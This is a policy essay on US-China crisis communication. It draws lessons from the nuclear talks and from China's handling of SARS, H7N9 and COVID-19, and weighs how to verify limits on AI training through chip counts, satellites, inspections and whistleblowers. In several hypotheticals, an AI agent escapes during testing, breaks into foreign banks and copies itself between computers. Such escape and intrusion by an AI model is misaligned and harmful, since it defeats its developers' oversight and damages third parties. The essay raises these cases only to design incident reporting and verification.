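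In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and later said the shootdown had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation. It had already cut off several military channels after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023, but they have made little use of the hotline since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

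There seem to be two reasons for the silence. In 2001 Chinese officials probably didn't know what they were allowed to say. Their leaders wanted to settle on a position first, and no ambitious official would risk contradicting it. In 2023 the leaders refused the call to show their anger. Better procedures, such as authorising a duty officer to receive and pass on facts without discussing blame, could help with the first problem but would do little about a deliberate refusal.

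If the AI incident channel had such an officer, he could write down how to stop the agent in the Chengdu hospital while politicians were still deciding how strongly to react. A channel that required a minister's approval for each conversation might spend the first day waiting for it.

### The seat belt argument

Chinese strategists have a more principled objection to crisis lines. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near America's. The strategists argue that making accidents less dangerous mainly helps the American side and may encourage it to take more risks. Some Chinese critics compare a crisis line to giving a seat belt to a driver who intends to speed. On this view, American commanders should worry about what would happen after a collision, because that might keep them away.

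The argument is sound in principle, but it holds only if a hotline makes American forces take many more risks. Suppose a hotline halves the chance that a collision leads to a battle. The total danger would rise only if American forces more than doubled their risky missions because they felt safer. They fly these missions mostly to collect intelligence and to assert their right to be there, and it is hard to believe that a hotline would make them fly twice as many. China's silence hasn't stopped the patrols either.

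The objection is even weaker for AI accidents. A company in California is unlikely to test an agent more recklessly because two governments can warn each other if it escapes. Beijing would need a different justification for resisting use of the AI channel.

### The memorandum of 2026

Beijing's attitude to military crisis communication seems to have changed. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make relations depend less on the two presidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

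Since then the delay has come mainly from Washington. Beijing is keen on the memorandum, but the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover, according to Kommersant's summary of a South China Morning Post report. Neither government had announced a signature by early December. Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares*, a Mexican report, notes that the governments also haven't said who would activate the channels or what each side would have to do.

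American and Chinese officers and defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon sent its principal director for China, and the Chinese military sent a senior colonel, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). People at that level can draft procedures but couldn't make decisions in a crisis over Taiwan. Higher-level talks resumed in September after a two-year break, when the Chinese general responsible for the Taiwan Strait met the American commander for the Pacific. Naval and air officers met in Shanghai in November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

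More meetings are welcome, but China held many before 2022 and then cancelled further ones. The memorandum would be a real advance if it set a deadline for answering calls and required both sides to keep the line open during political disputes. Regular test calls would soon show whether both sides intended to comply.

### What was said in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first three-way talks between the leaders of their countries. Their declaration has four points, and nuclear weapons come last, after UN reform, oil products and criticism of the International Criminal Court. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

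The sentence about nuclear war comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and China had already endorsed it with the other four recognised nuclear powers in 2022. The promise of a three-way dialogue was new, but the leaders set no timetable and didn't mention reductions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. In Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

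It is less clear whether China moved on limits. An American official quoted by Scripps News said that in September Xi gave no opening for a three-way arms agreement and pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals. The Arms Control Association noted that his published remarks in Shenzhen called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Kang nevertheless reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* that China still insists on those cuts. Xi may have left out the demand simply to be polite to his guests.

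Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they agree but ask whether he will cut his own arsenal by 2,000. If he was quoting a serious offer, it would be a large change. America would keep about 3,000 warheads, roughly five times as many as China has now, and could make part of the cut by dismantling weapons it has already retired. But Trump still called the cut "a hard thing to do". He often paraphrases loosely, and no Chinese official has published such a number. American negotiators could find out whether the offer is serious by asking China to put it in writing.

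Xi's position on communication has changed more clearly. In Shenzhen, he called for open channels and for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. He would have little reason to propose more crisis lines if he still thought they mainly helped reckless Americans. He may feel more secure now that his arsenal is larger, or he may have realized that Chinese forces could cause an accident too.

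### How well the nuclear record predicts AI policy

The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China, while its lead in AI is a matter of months. China therefore has less reason to fear that equal limits would leave it far behind in AI than in nuclear weapons. The American advantage in chips is much larger, which makes them more comparable to nuclear weapons, and Chinese negotiators might ask for a deal on chips first.

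The Soviet Union's behaviour suggests that a country's willingness to accept limits depends a great deal on how far behind it is. In 1946 it rejected an American plan for international control of nuclear technology, partly because the plan would have stopped Soviet scientists from building a bomb when only America had one. In 1972, after roughly catching up, it signed its first agreement to limit long-range missiles. If China behaves similarly, it will become more willing to accept AI limits as the gap closes, which is a problem for Amodei's plan to widen the gap before negotiating. Waiting for parity is also dangerous, because by 1972 both superpowers had already built thousands of warheads, and an AI agreement that came equally late might be useless.

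China's reasons for keeping its nuclear forces secret apply only partly to AI. A missile may not survive a war if the enemy can find it, but a data centre can operate even if its location is known. Beijing would still have reason to hide how many advanced chips it owns, because an accurate count would show Washington where its export controls were failing. It might accept inspections more readily if the United States promised not to use them to find gaps in those controls, though it would have trouble believing the promise.

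Of the obstacles in the nuclear talks, Beijing's linking of them to Taiwan probably applies most directly to AI. Beijing could suspend the new AI dialogue after the next large arms sale to Taiwan, as it did with the nuclear talks. If the two sides exchanged a test message on the incident channel every day, Washington would at least know within a day that Beijing had stopped answering.

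## Cooperation on infectious disease from SARS to COVID-19

China's record on infectious disease is a better guide than its record on arms control to how it might use the AI incident channel. When a new disease appears in China, other countries need to hear about it within days, but telling them can hurt China's trade, tourism and prestige. Since 2002 China has concealed one dangerous outbreak and reported another promptly. In a third, COVID-19, it reported some information promptly and concealed some.

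### How Beijing came to admit SARS

A new and often fatal pneumonia, later named SARS, spread through the southern province of Guangdong in late 2002. Seligsohn writes in *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship* that local officials hid it from Beijing as well as the public. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard a rumour of the outbreak from an unofficial source on 10 February 2003. When it asked the Chinese government, officials replied that the outbreak was "under control".

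A WHO team that included two Americans began its visit in Beijing on 23 March 2003 but had to wait until 3 April for permission to travel to Guangdong. By the time it got there, the worst was over in the south and the disease was spreading in Beijing. Officials there took some patients out of hospitals and drove them around to hide them from the foreign experts (Medical Xpress, 2013).

A retired military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the Beijing outbreak. On 20 April the government acknowledged the outbreak, dismissed senior officials and put a vice-premier in charge of the health ministry. About 40 people from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then joined the WHO's Beijing office, entering China on UN papers instead of American ones. SARS killed nearly 800 people worldwide before health workers stopped it in July.

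Outside pressure seems to have helped. The WHO issued its toughest travel warning on 2 April, and the team got permission the next day. Beijing could hardly complain of unfair treatment, because the WHO had issued warnings about other countries too. The WHO had little legal power, since its rules at the time required countries to report only three diseases. Its members later widened the rules to cover any outbreak that might become an international emergency, but the WHO still had no means of enforcing them.

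### Building an influenza network

The CDC opened an office in Beijing in 2003. A year later it began a large project with its new Chinese counterpart, China CDC, to detect dangerous influenza early. Flu viruses move between people, poultry and pigs, and China has enormous numbers of all three living close together.

The network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals in 2000 to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals by 2014, according to *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019). The researchers come from the organisations that did the work, so they aren't neutral judges of it, but the growth is easy to measure. More than 2,500 Chinese health workers received training with American support.

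China paid for most of the expansion, including $46 million in 2009. The Americans mainly contributed training, quality checks and new laboratory methods, and in return they got better information for choosing the strains in each year's flu vaccine. During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, the CDC gave China the genetic sequence of the virus. Chinese scientists used it to make test kits and gave some of them to 13 other countries.

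Cooperation was much worse on animal disease. When H5N1 bird flu returned in 2004 and 2005, China CDC reported human cases at once, but the agricultural authorities kept missing the outbreaks in poultry, which should have been easier to find. American officials told Congress that China was "uncooperative" because the WHO wasn't receiving the bird samples it needed. Cooperation on AI could be uneven in the same way, since responsibility for it in Beijing is split among even more bodies.

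### Reporting H7N9 and fighting Ebola

In late February 2013 health workers in Shanghai took samples from patients with severe pneumonia and found none of the usual causes. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses*, which compares this outbreak with COVID-19, reports that the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center preliminarily identified a new bird flu virus on 22 March. China CDC confirmed three human infections on 29 March. On 31 March the government reported them to the WHO and China CDC posted the full genomes online, as the China-WHO Joint Mission recorded.

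China therefore published the sequences nine days after the first finding and two days after national confirmation. After H5N1 killed a child in Hong Kong in 1997, more than seven months passed before anyone published that virus's genome, according to *Genomic surveillance of avian-origin influenza A viruses causing human disease*. Faster machines explain much of the improvement, but not why China published at once.

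China also sent samples of the virus, called H7N9, to qualified laboratories abroad. Experts from the United States, Europe and Australia joined a mission to Beijing and Shanghai in April, and two CDC epidemiologists helped their Chinese colleagues design studies. China had less to lose by being open than in 2003, because H7N9 rarely spread from person to person and travel bans were unlikely. The episode is still good evidence that Chinese health authorities can report a frightening discovery quickly.

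The following year American and Chinese scientists worked together in Sierra Leone during the West African Ebola epidemic. The Americans had experience with Ebola; China had little, but it had the people and money to help. *Global Disease Detection*, an account of the CDC programme that supported much of the agency's work in China, traces the partnership to joint laboratory work since 2006. Ebola was an easy case for cooperation because neither government had an outbreak of its own to hide.

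In 2015 the United States and China both backed plans for an African disease control agency, according to The Carter Center. American officials were already becoming uneasy about the project. Some told Seligsohn they suspected that China wanted African samples to track people by their DNA, but she found no public evidence that it had done so.

### Missing samples and missing staff

H7N9 kept changing, and by 2018 it had killed about 40% of the people known to have caught it. That August, the New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of the virus from the United States for more than a year, despite an international agreement to share them (Baumgaertner 2018, *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus*). Fierce Pharma's *China has withheld samples of deadly avian influenza strain from U.S. researchers* suggested that the trade war had disrupted the exchange. The dates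 don't fit that explanation well, because the withholding must have begun by the summer of 2017, about a year before the main American tariffs.

China replied that it had never stopped sharing data. *China has consistently shared H7N9 virus data, WHO says* (Li) cites the WHO's statement that China CDC had continued to upload genetic sequences, and Chinese scientists were still uploading them in 2019. Both accounts can be true. A sequence is enough to design a test, but researchers also want the virus itself, for example to check whether an existing vaccine would work against it. Similarly, after an AI accident, a company could publish a report and still refuse to let outsiders examine the model.

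The United States was withdrawing at the same time. The CDC's staff in China fell from about 47 when Trump took office in January 2017 to about 14 before COVID-19, according to *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard. Linda Quick, the American adviser to China's training programme for epidemiologists, left in 2019 after learning that her post would end that September (KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020)). Beijing also made joint work harder in April 2018, when it began requiring data from international research to pass through government data centres before foreign scientists could use it.

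A larger American office might not have learned of COVID-19 any sooner. The heads of the two countries' disease control agencies had spoken by telephone by 3 January 2020, so American officials could still reach the top of China CDC. But they had lost daily contact at lower levels, where an adviser might have heard from a former trainee that something was wrong in Wuhan.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

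Most of the dates below come from an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A commercial laboratory has most of the genome and alerts officials in Wuhan |
| 31 December | The WHO's Beijing office spots a notice on the Wuhan government's website |
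| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology finishes decoding the virus |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission orders laboratories to hand over or destroy samples |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai decodes the virus and warns the Commission |
| 11 January | Zhang publishes the genome without official permission |
| 12 January | Government laboratories release their sequences |
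| 20 January | China says that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 January | The WHO declares a global emergency |

Police in Wuhan suppressed early warnings about the new coronavirus. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor there, had told former classmates in a private chat about patients with a disease like SARS. On 3 January 2020 the police made him sign a statement saying that he had spread false information. He later caught the virus and died.

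The order of 3 January came from Beijing. U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* reproduces the order, which required laboratories without official approval to pass their samples to designated institutions or destroy them on the spot. The Commission also forbade laboratories to publish anything about the virus without authorisation. Officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release and verify the results. That is a reasonable explanation for taking samples away from ordinary laboratories, but because a genetic sequence can't infect anybody, it is a poor explanation for withholding one.

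Because of the delay, scientists in Thailand who found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Between 2 and 30 January the outbreak grew at least a hundredfold, according to later Chinese data, though no one can say how much of that growth an earlier warning would have prevented.

In 2020, government laboratories released the genome of the COVID-19 virus ten days after the first of them had decoded it, about as long as China took with H7N9 in 2013. But in 2013 the national laboratory spent much of that time confirming what the virus was, while in 2020 several laboratories had the whole sequence and were waiting for permission to publish it. According to the comparison study, identifying the virus took 31 days for H7N9 and 12 for COVID-19. Chinese scientists had therefore become much faster at identifying a new virus, but the government had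 become slower to let them release their findings.

Accounts differ on when the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* reports that the Shanghai health commission ordered the closure on 12 January, the day after he published the genome, and gave no specific reason. Kang (2024), in *Chinese scientist who first published COVID sequence stages protest*, says that China's top health official ordered it shut on 6 January. There may have been two orders. If the 6 January date is right, that closure can't have been a punishment for publishing, but it would have come the day after Zhang warned the government. Zhang later lost a post at China CDC, and in 2024 he slept outside his laboratory after guards locked him out. The health centre that housed the laboratory said it had closed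 the building for safety reasons.

The WHO publicly praised China's openness, but its officials complained in private. Its representative in Beijing told colleagues that China was giving them information "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. The WHO mostly tried flattery in 2020, whereas it had threatened China's economy with travel warnings in 2003, and it isn't clear that flattery produced more information. Seligsohn correctly points out that China responded much faster to COVID-19 than to SARS. Steps that had once taken months took weeks, but the new virus spread so quickly that this was still too slow.

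### The search for the origin

Nobody has established where the virus came from. Many virologists think it passed to people from an animal, possibly at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect an accident at a laboratory there. American intelligence agencies have disagreed. China's refusal to share evidence makes both possibilities harder to test, so we can't infer from the refusal alone which is true.

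Some evidence was lost at the start when officials disinfected the market before scientists had sampled the animals, according to ABC News' *Toxic*, another Associated Press investigation. Seligsohn calls this standard practice in Chinese outbreaks. Over the next few months, the Chinese foreign ministry took over negotiating the WHO's visits, and the schedule for the first large mission left out nearly everything related to the virus's origin.

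A WHO team finally spent four weeks in China in early 2021. It asked for the raw data on 174 of the earliest known patients, but Dominic Dwyer, an Australian scientist on the team, said it got only a summary. The individual records could have shown when each patient fell ill and where they had been. Chinese officials cited privacy. They also arranged for market workers to tell the team that nobody had sold live wild animals there. After the WHO's director-general said it was too early to rule out a laboratory accident, China told the WHO to conduct any future missions elsewhere.

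In June 2025 the WHO's advisory group, SAGO, published its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. It found that the available evidence favoured a natural jump from bats, directly or through another animal, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident. The WHO said China still hadn't shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. However, Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive* quotes SAGO's chair as saying that China had provided the sequences. The other two gaps seem undisputed. Other governments also hadn't given the WHO the intelligence reports it had requested on the virus's origin (CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*).

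China's foreign ministry says the country has been open and has contributed more than any other to the search for the origin of COVID-19. Seligsohn argued in 2022 that Chinese officials probably didn't know the origin and weren't hiding information they had. The claim that they weren't hiding information has looked weaker since 2023, when Chinese researchers posted genetic data from the Wuhan market, including traces of raccoon dogs, and then removed it. They had collected the samples three years earlier.

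### Why China withheld information

There are three main explanations, and each fits a different part of the story.

Fear of blame best explains why Wuhan officials misled the central government in the last days of December 2019. Ray Yip, who once ran the U.S. CDC's office in China, thinks they were trying to save their jobs. They remembered that Beijing had fired officials over SARS. Those dismissals were supposed to discourage cover-ups, but local officials may also have learned from them that an outbreak could end their careers. After SARS, China had built an online system for reporting unexplained pneumonia, so that news of an outbreak wouldn't depend on local politicians. It did little good in Wuhan, where doctors still waited for their superiors' approval to report cases.

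National policy best explains most of the withholding of information. The central government was itself restricting information from 3 January, so local officials' fear can't explain what was withheld after that. Beijing issued the ban on publishing, and Xi later ordered new controls on virus research. A media directive forbade reports on the virus's origin without permission. These controls have lasted for years, long after the officials who first hid the outbreak lost any influence over it.

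Bad relations with Washington explain less of China's secrecy about outbreaks than many people assume. China hid SARS when relations were fairly good, and its order of 3 January 2020 came more than two months before Trump began speaking of the "China virus". It also kept information from the WHO and its own citizens. But hostility made the later search for the virus's origin much harder. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan, and American politicians blamed a Chinese laboratory. After that, any Chinese scientist who found useful evidence risked helping the American side.

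### What to expect after an AI accident in China

Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test at a company in Hangzhou and starts breaking into banks abroad. If fear of blame is the main problem, the company might tell nobody, or tell only city officials who hope to fix the damage before Beijing notices. An American who called on the incident channel would then reach a Chinese official who knew nothing about the escape. The best remedies would not depend on courage, such as logs that go automatically to a national regulator and protection from punishment for companies that report early.

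Those remedies would achieve much less if national policy is the problem. Beijing might know within hours, order the engineers to say nothing, and send Washington a short notice once China's leaders had agreed on the wording. Better reporting inside China would then inform only Beijing. The United States would need its own means of detecting the agent, and might get the most useful technical details from a Chinese engineer willing to take the risk Zhang took.

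If relations with the United States matter most, China's response to an AI accident would depend on when it happened. China might report it quickly in the month before a summit, but not at all in the month after an arms sale to Taiwan. Regular contact between specialists would then help. So would an international body that both governments could talk to without seeming to give in, but AI has no equivalent of the WHO that both accept.

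COVID-19 suggests that an AI accident could involve all of these problems in turn, beginning with a frightened local official. Beijing took over within about a week in 2020, faster than it did during SARS, but an agent that copies itself between computers could do most of its damage in less time than that. The response to H7N9 in 2013 is the best reason to expect a better outcome, because the scientists had rehearsed with foreign colleagues for years and their superiors let them publish.

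### The Tianjin guidelines and the state of contact since

Scientists agreed on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in 2021, when the two governments were barely cooperating on disease. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies, produced the guidelines, which set out ten principles for codes of conduct in the life sciences. Under these principles, for example, researchers should consider how others might misuse their work, and institutions should train staff and supervise risky projects.

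The guidelines began with a Chinese proposal at meetings on the treaty banning biological weapons, and they are a modest example of China starting a safety measure and accepting foreign help to improve it. But they are voluntary and don't oblige anyone to report a laboratory accident to another country, and they would not have made China release the data that the WHO wanted from Wuhan.

Official contact has shrunk further. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years, after the institute failed to hand over records of US-funded research. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health closed its restricted databases to Chinese institutions. The next month Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries that Washington considers a concern. Such research involves experiments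 that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

The funding bans are defensible, because a government needn't pay for risky experiments that it can't supervise, and the missing records from Wuhan show that a grant doesn't guarantee access. But officials can stop funding experiments and still exchange information about outbreaks, and to some extent they do. The US CDC says on its website that it keeps an office in Beijing, though it doesn't say how many people still work there. It also says that it helps to train Chinese epidemiologists and has regularly held online meetings with China CDC since early in the pandemic.

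America's departure from the WHO, which took effect in January 2026, may matter more in the next emergency. American government scientists got into Guangdong in 2003, and into China again in February 2020, as members of WHO teams. Without a place on such a team, the US government would have to ask the Chinese government for access directly, which Seligsohn found the CDC had considered much harder even in the 1990s.

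## What could be shared or checked without trust

Washington can't count on Beijing to report its own accidents, still less its own cheating. But a limit on AI might work without Chinese honesty, as long as there was a good enough chance of catching a breach in time. Achieving that is partly an engineering problem.

### How much detection is enough

In the first payoff table, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection, *q*, reaches 1/3. That is a low bar, because winning an uncontested race is worth 5 there, only slightly more than the 4 for keeping the deal. Many people believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate everyone else for good. If undetected cheating is worth *W* instead of 5, and a country that is caught still gets 2, cheating pays *W*(1 − *q*) + 2*q* on average. Deterring it requires

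*q* ≥ (*W* − 4)/(*W* − 2).

A prize of 10 raises the required chance of detection to 3/4, a prize of 20 to about 8/9, and a prize of 100 to 98%. If one undetected success would decide everything, no realistic inspection system could deter a government that was sure of succeeding. A government that feared losing control of what it built would value the prize less. If it valued the prize at 3, as in the second payoff table, it would have no reason to cheat on a rival that was keeping the deal.

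The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Suppose that even when China is honest, a false alarm wrecks the agreement with probability *f*. The value of honesty to China then falls to 4 − 2*f*, and the required chance of detection rises to (1 + 2*f*)/3. If *f* is 1/4, America must catch half of all breaches instead of a third. False alarms can make cheating more attractive because a country that expects to be wrongly accused has less to lose by cheating.

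Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips from outside, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. If each layer independently had a one-in-four chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one would catch it is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. That would deter cheating for a prize of 10 but not for a prize of 20. The true figure would probably be lower, because a government skilled enough to fool one layer is more likely to fool another.

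### Checking a limit on large training runs

The most detailed plan comes from MIRI, whose proposed halt could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on the number of arithmetical operations a developer may use to train a model. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart explain that they use the number of operations as a proxy for danger because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for a more direct rule. A milder limit would need much the same checks.

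**Declaring data centres.** Each government would list its large data centres and the chips in them. Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records for billing. A 2023 American executive order required some companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 technical mechanisms, concludes that such reporting is workable, but that America, Britain and the European Union all lack an independent way to check what companies report. The obvious way for a government to cheat is to leave a data centre off its list.

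**Counting chips.** Inspectors could compare the lists with the number of chips that factories have produced. It helps that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only three companies make the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million such chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Smuggling is the main way to evade this check. Washington could practise such checks on its existing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera around a data centre, and rates the method as relatively established.

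Satellites could search for data centres missing from the lists. A centre with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

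The table combines their findings with some arithmetic. The times are based on an assumed speed of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, about half an H100's top speed at low precision.

| Hidden H100s | Can satellites find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No, they fit in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 300 years |
| 1,000 | Rarely, the cooling units resemble a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
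| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner disguises them | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very probably, though concealment is possible | 3 hours | 4 months |

Under MIRI's limit, a hidden data centre just small enough for satellites to miss could finish a banned training run in little more than a day. Some other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The same centre would need three years to reach that limit, and a centre that could reach it in four months would use about as much electricity as a small city. A higher limit is therefore much easier to check, but it allows much more dangerous models.

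Electricity records could help find smaller sites, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power day and night. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise false alarms. The method would also depend on records from China's state-owned grid companies, which Beijing could falsify.

**Inspecting.** Inspectors would visit declared sites and could demand access to suspicious ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work at nuclear sites, including a few civilian ones in China. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how the agency's methods might apply to AI. MIRI's draft gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed in the table,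 16 chips would take two years to reach the limit.

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. But a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one running a model for customers, so a host country could show inspectors every chip and still hide what the chips are doing.

**Checking the work on the chips.** *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, describes a way to check what AI chips have been used for without revealing secrets. In one version, a device on the cables between the chips records a short code for all the data that passes. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it matches. Suppose American inspectors want to examine a week's work at a Chinese company. The company sends the data to a neutral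 data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there compare the data with the codes and test whether the work was legal. They report only the result, so neither the Chinese model nor the American tests are revealed to the other side.

Some of the technology for checking without trust already exists. Nvidia's recent chips support "confidential computing", which lets someone run an agreed program on private data and prove that they ran that program. The non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a joint test in which each could keep its data private. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks this technology is good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a serious attack by America or China, because its designers didn't plan for such attackers. Programs that recognise AI training from power and network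 use have reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the training.

The neutral data centre and the cable devices don't yet exist in a form that governments could use. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. They judge that rules on data centres can't be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. New meters inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, or roughly five to eight years in all. The extra circuits in one design would take up less than 1% of an H100, so the larger expense may be replacing older chips that lack them. Baker and colleagues expect that, until this research advances, governments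 will be able to get round all the layers that rely on chips and devices, for example by tampering with the hardware or disguising one kind of work as another.

**Protecting whistleblowers.** A secret project needs skilled people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands could contribute to frontier research. An agreement could give them a private way to contact inspectors and a safe place to go afterwards. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple enough to start now, but can't say how well they would work. A government could keep the project small and staff it with its most loyal engineers. Chinese engineers who remember what happened to the doctors and scientists who spoke out about COVID-19 would also have good reason to stay silent.

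### What could still go wrong

Smuggling matters more than the share of missing chips suggests, because a hidden centre with 10,000 chips would need only 1% of the million chips that researchers may never trace.

The amount of computing needed for a given ability is also falling, by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. The hidden centre that needed three years to train it would then need about a day. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the other checks do, because smaller centres are much harder to find. MIRI proposes restricting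 research into better training methods as well, but that would be far harder to check than a limit on hardware. Without such restrictions, a limit on training might hold for several years but probably not for decades.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things against objective standards, but no comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. This problem applies to a promise not to build a deceptive model or one that can design a pathogen, but it applies less to a limit on training, because chips and electricity are physical.

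Both governments might also refuse the inspections. Beijing is reluctant to reveal how many chips it has. Washington would worry about Chinese inspectors in data centres that also serve American intelligence agencies, and American companies would worry about their trade secrets. The neutral data centre could reduce these fears, but each side would have to trust the equipment inside it. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can fully check an advanced chip after its manufacture without destroying it. They suggest making the monitoring devices with older technology, in factories where both sides can watch. In their forecast, they already assume that AI methods will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites. They also assume that governments will make a serious effort, which neither government has begun.

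Counting chips works because so few companies can make them, and it will work less well as more companies, including Chinese ones, learn how. Ansari thinks the opportunity may last only about as long as it takes to develop the most important checks. Five years is also much longer than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down.

If inspectors caught China training a banned model, it isn't clear what anyone could do. MIRI's draft agreement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, then allows countries to disrupt the project. But China and America would both sit on the council in charge of the agreement, and sabotaging a Chinese data centre could start a war. The most realistic remedy is for America to resume its own training, as the payoff table assumes. That deters cheating only if America can catch up before the Chinese project succeeds, so America would need to keep its chips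 and research teams ready.

A limit set well below the level at which a model becomes decisive would leave more time to respond. But a low limit is also the hardest to check from outside, so any choice of number involves a tradeoff between the two. Negotiators could start with a high limit that satellites and inspectors can roughly check today, then lower it as better tools arrive. The initial limit would give little protection against a single very dangerous training run, but it would show whether both sides admit inspectors and correct mistakes.

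### Which safety research rivals can share

America and China could develop some of these checks together. The usual objection is that any safety research America shares will help China catch up, and this sometimes happens. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models both better behaved and more useful.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests four questions to ask before sharing work with a rival. Would it make the most advanced AI more capable? Would it help the rival more than oneself? Would it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid? Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in a shared tool? The paper applies these questions to four kinds of research.

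| Research | Why it might be safe to share | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
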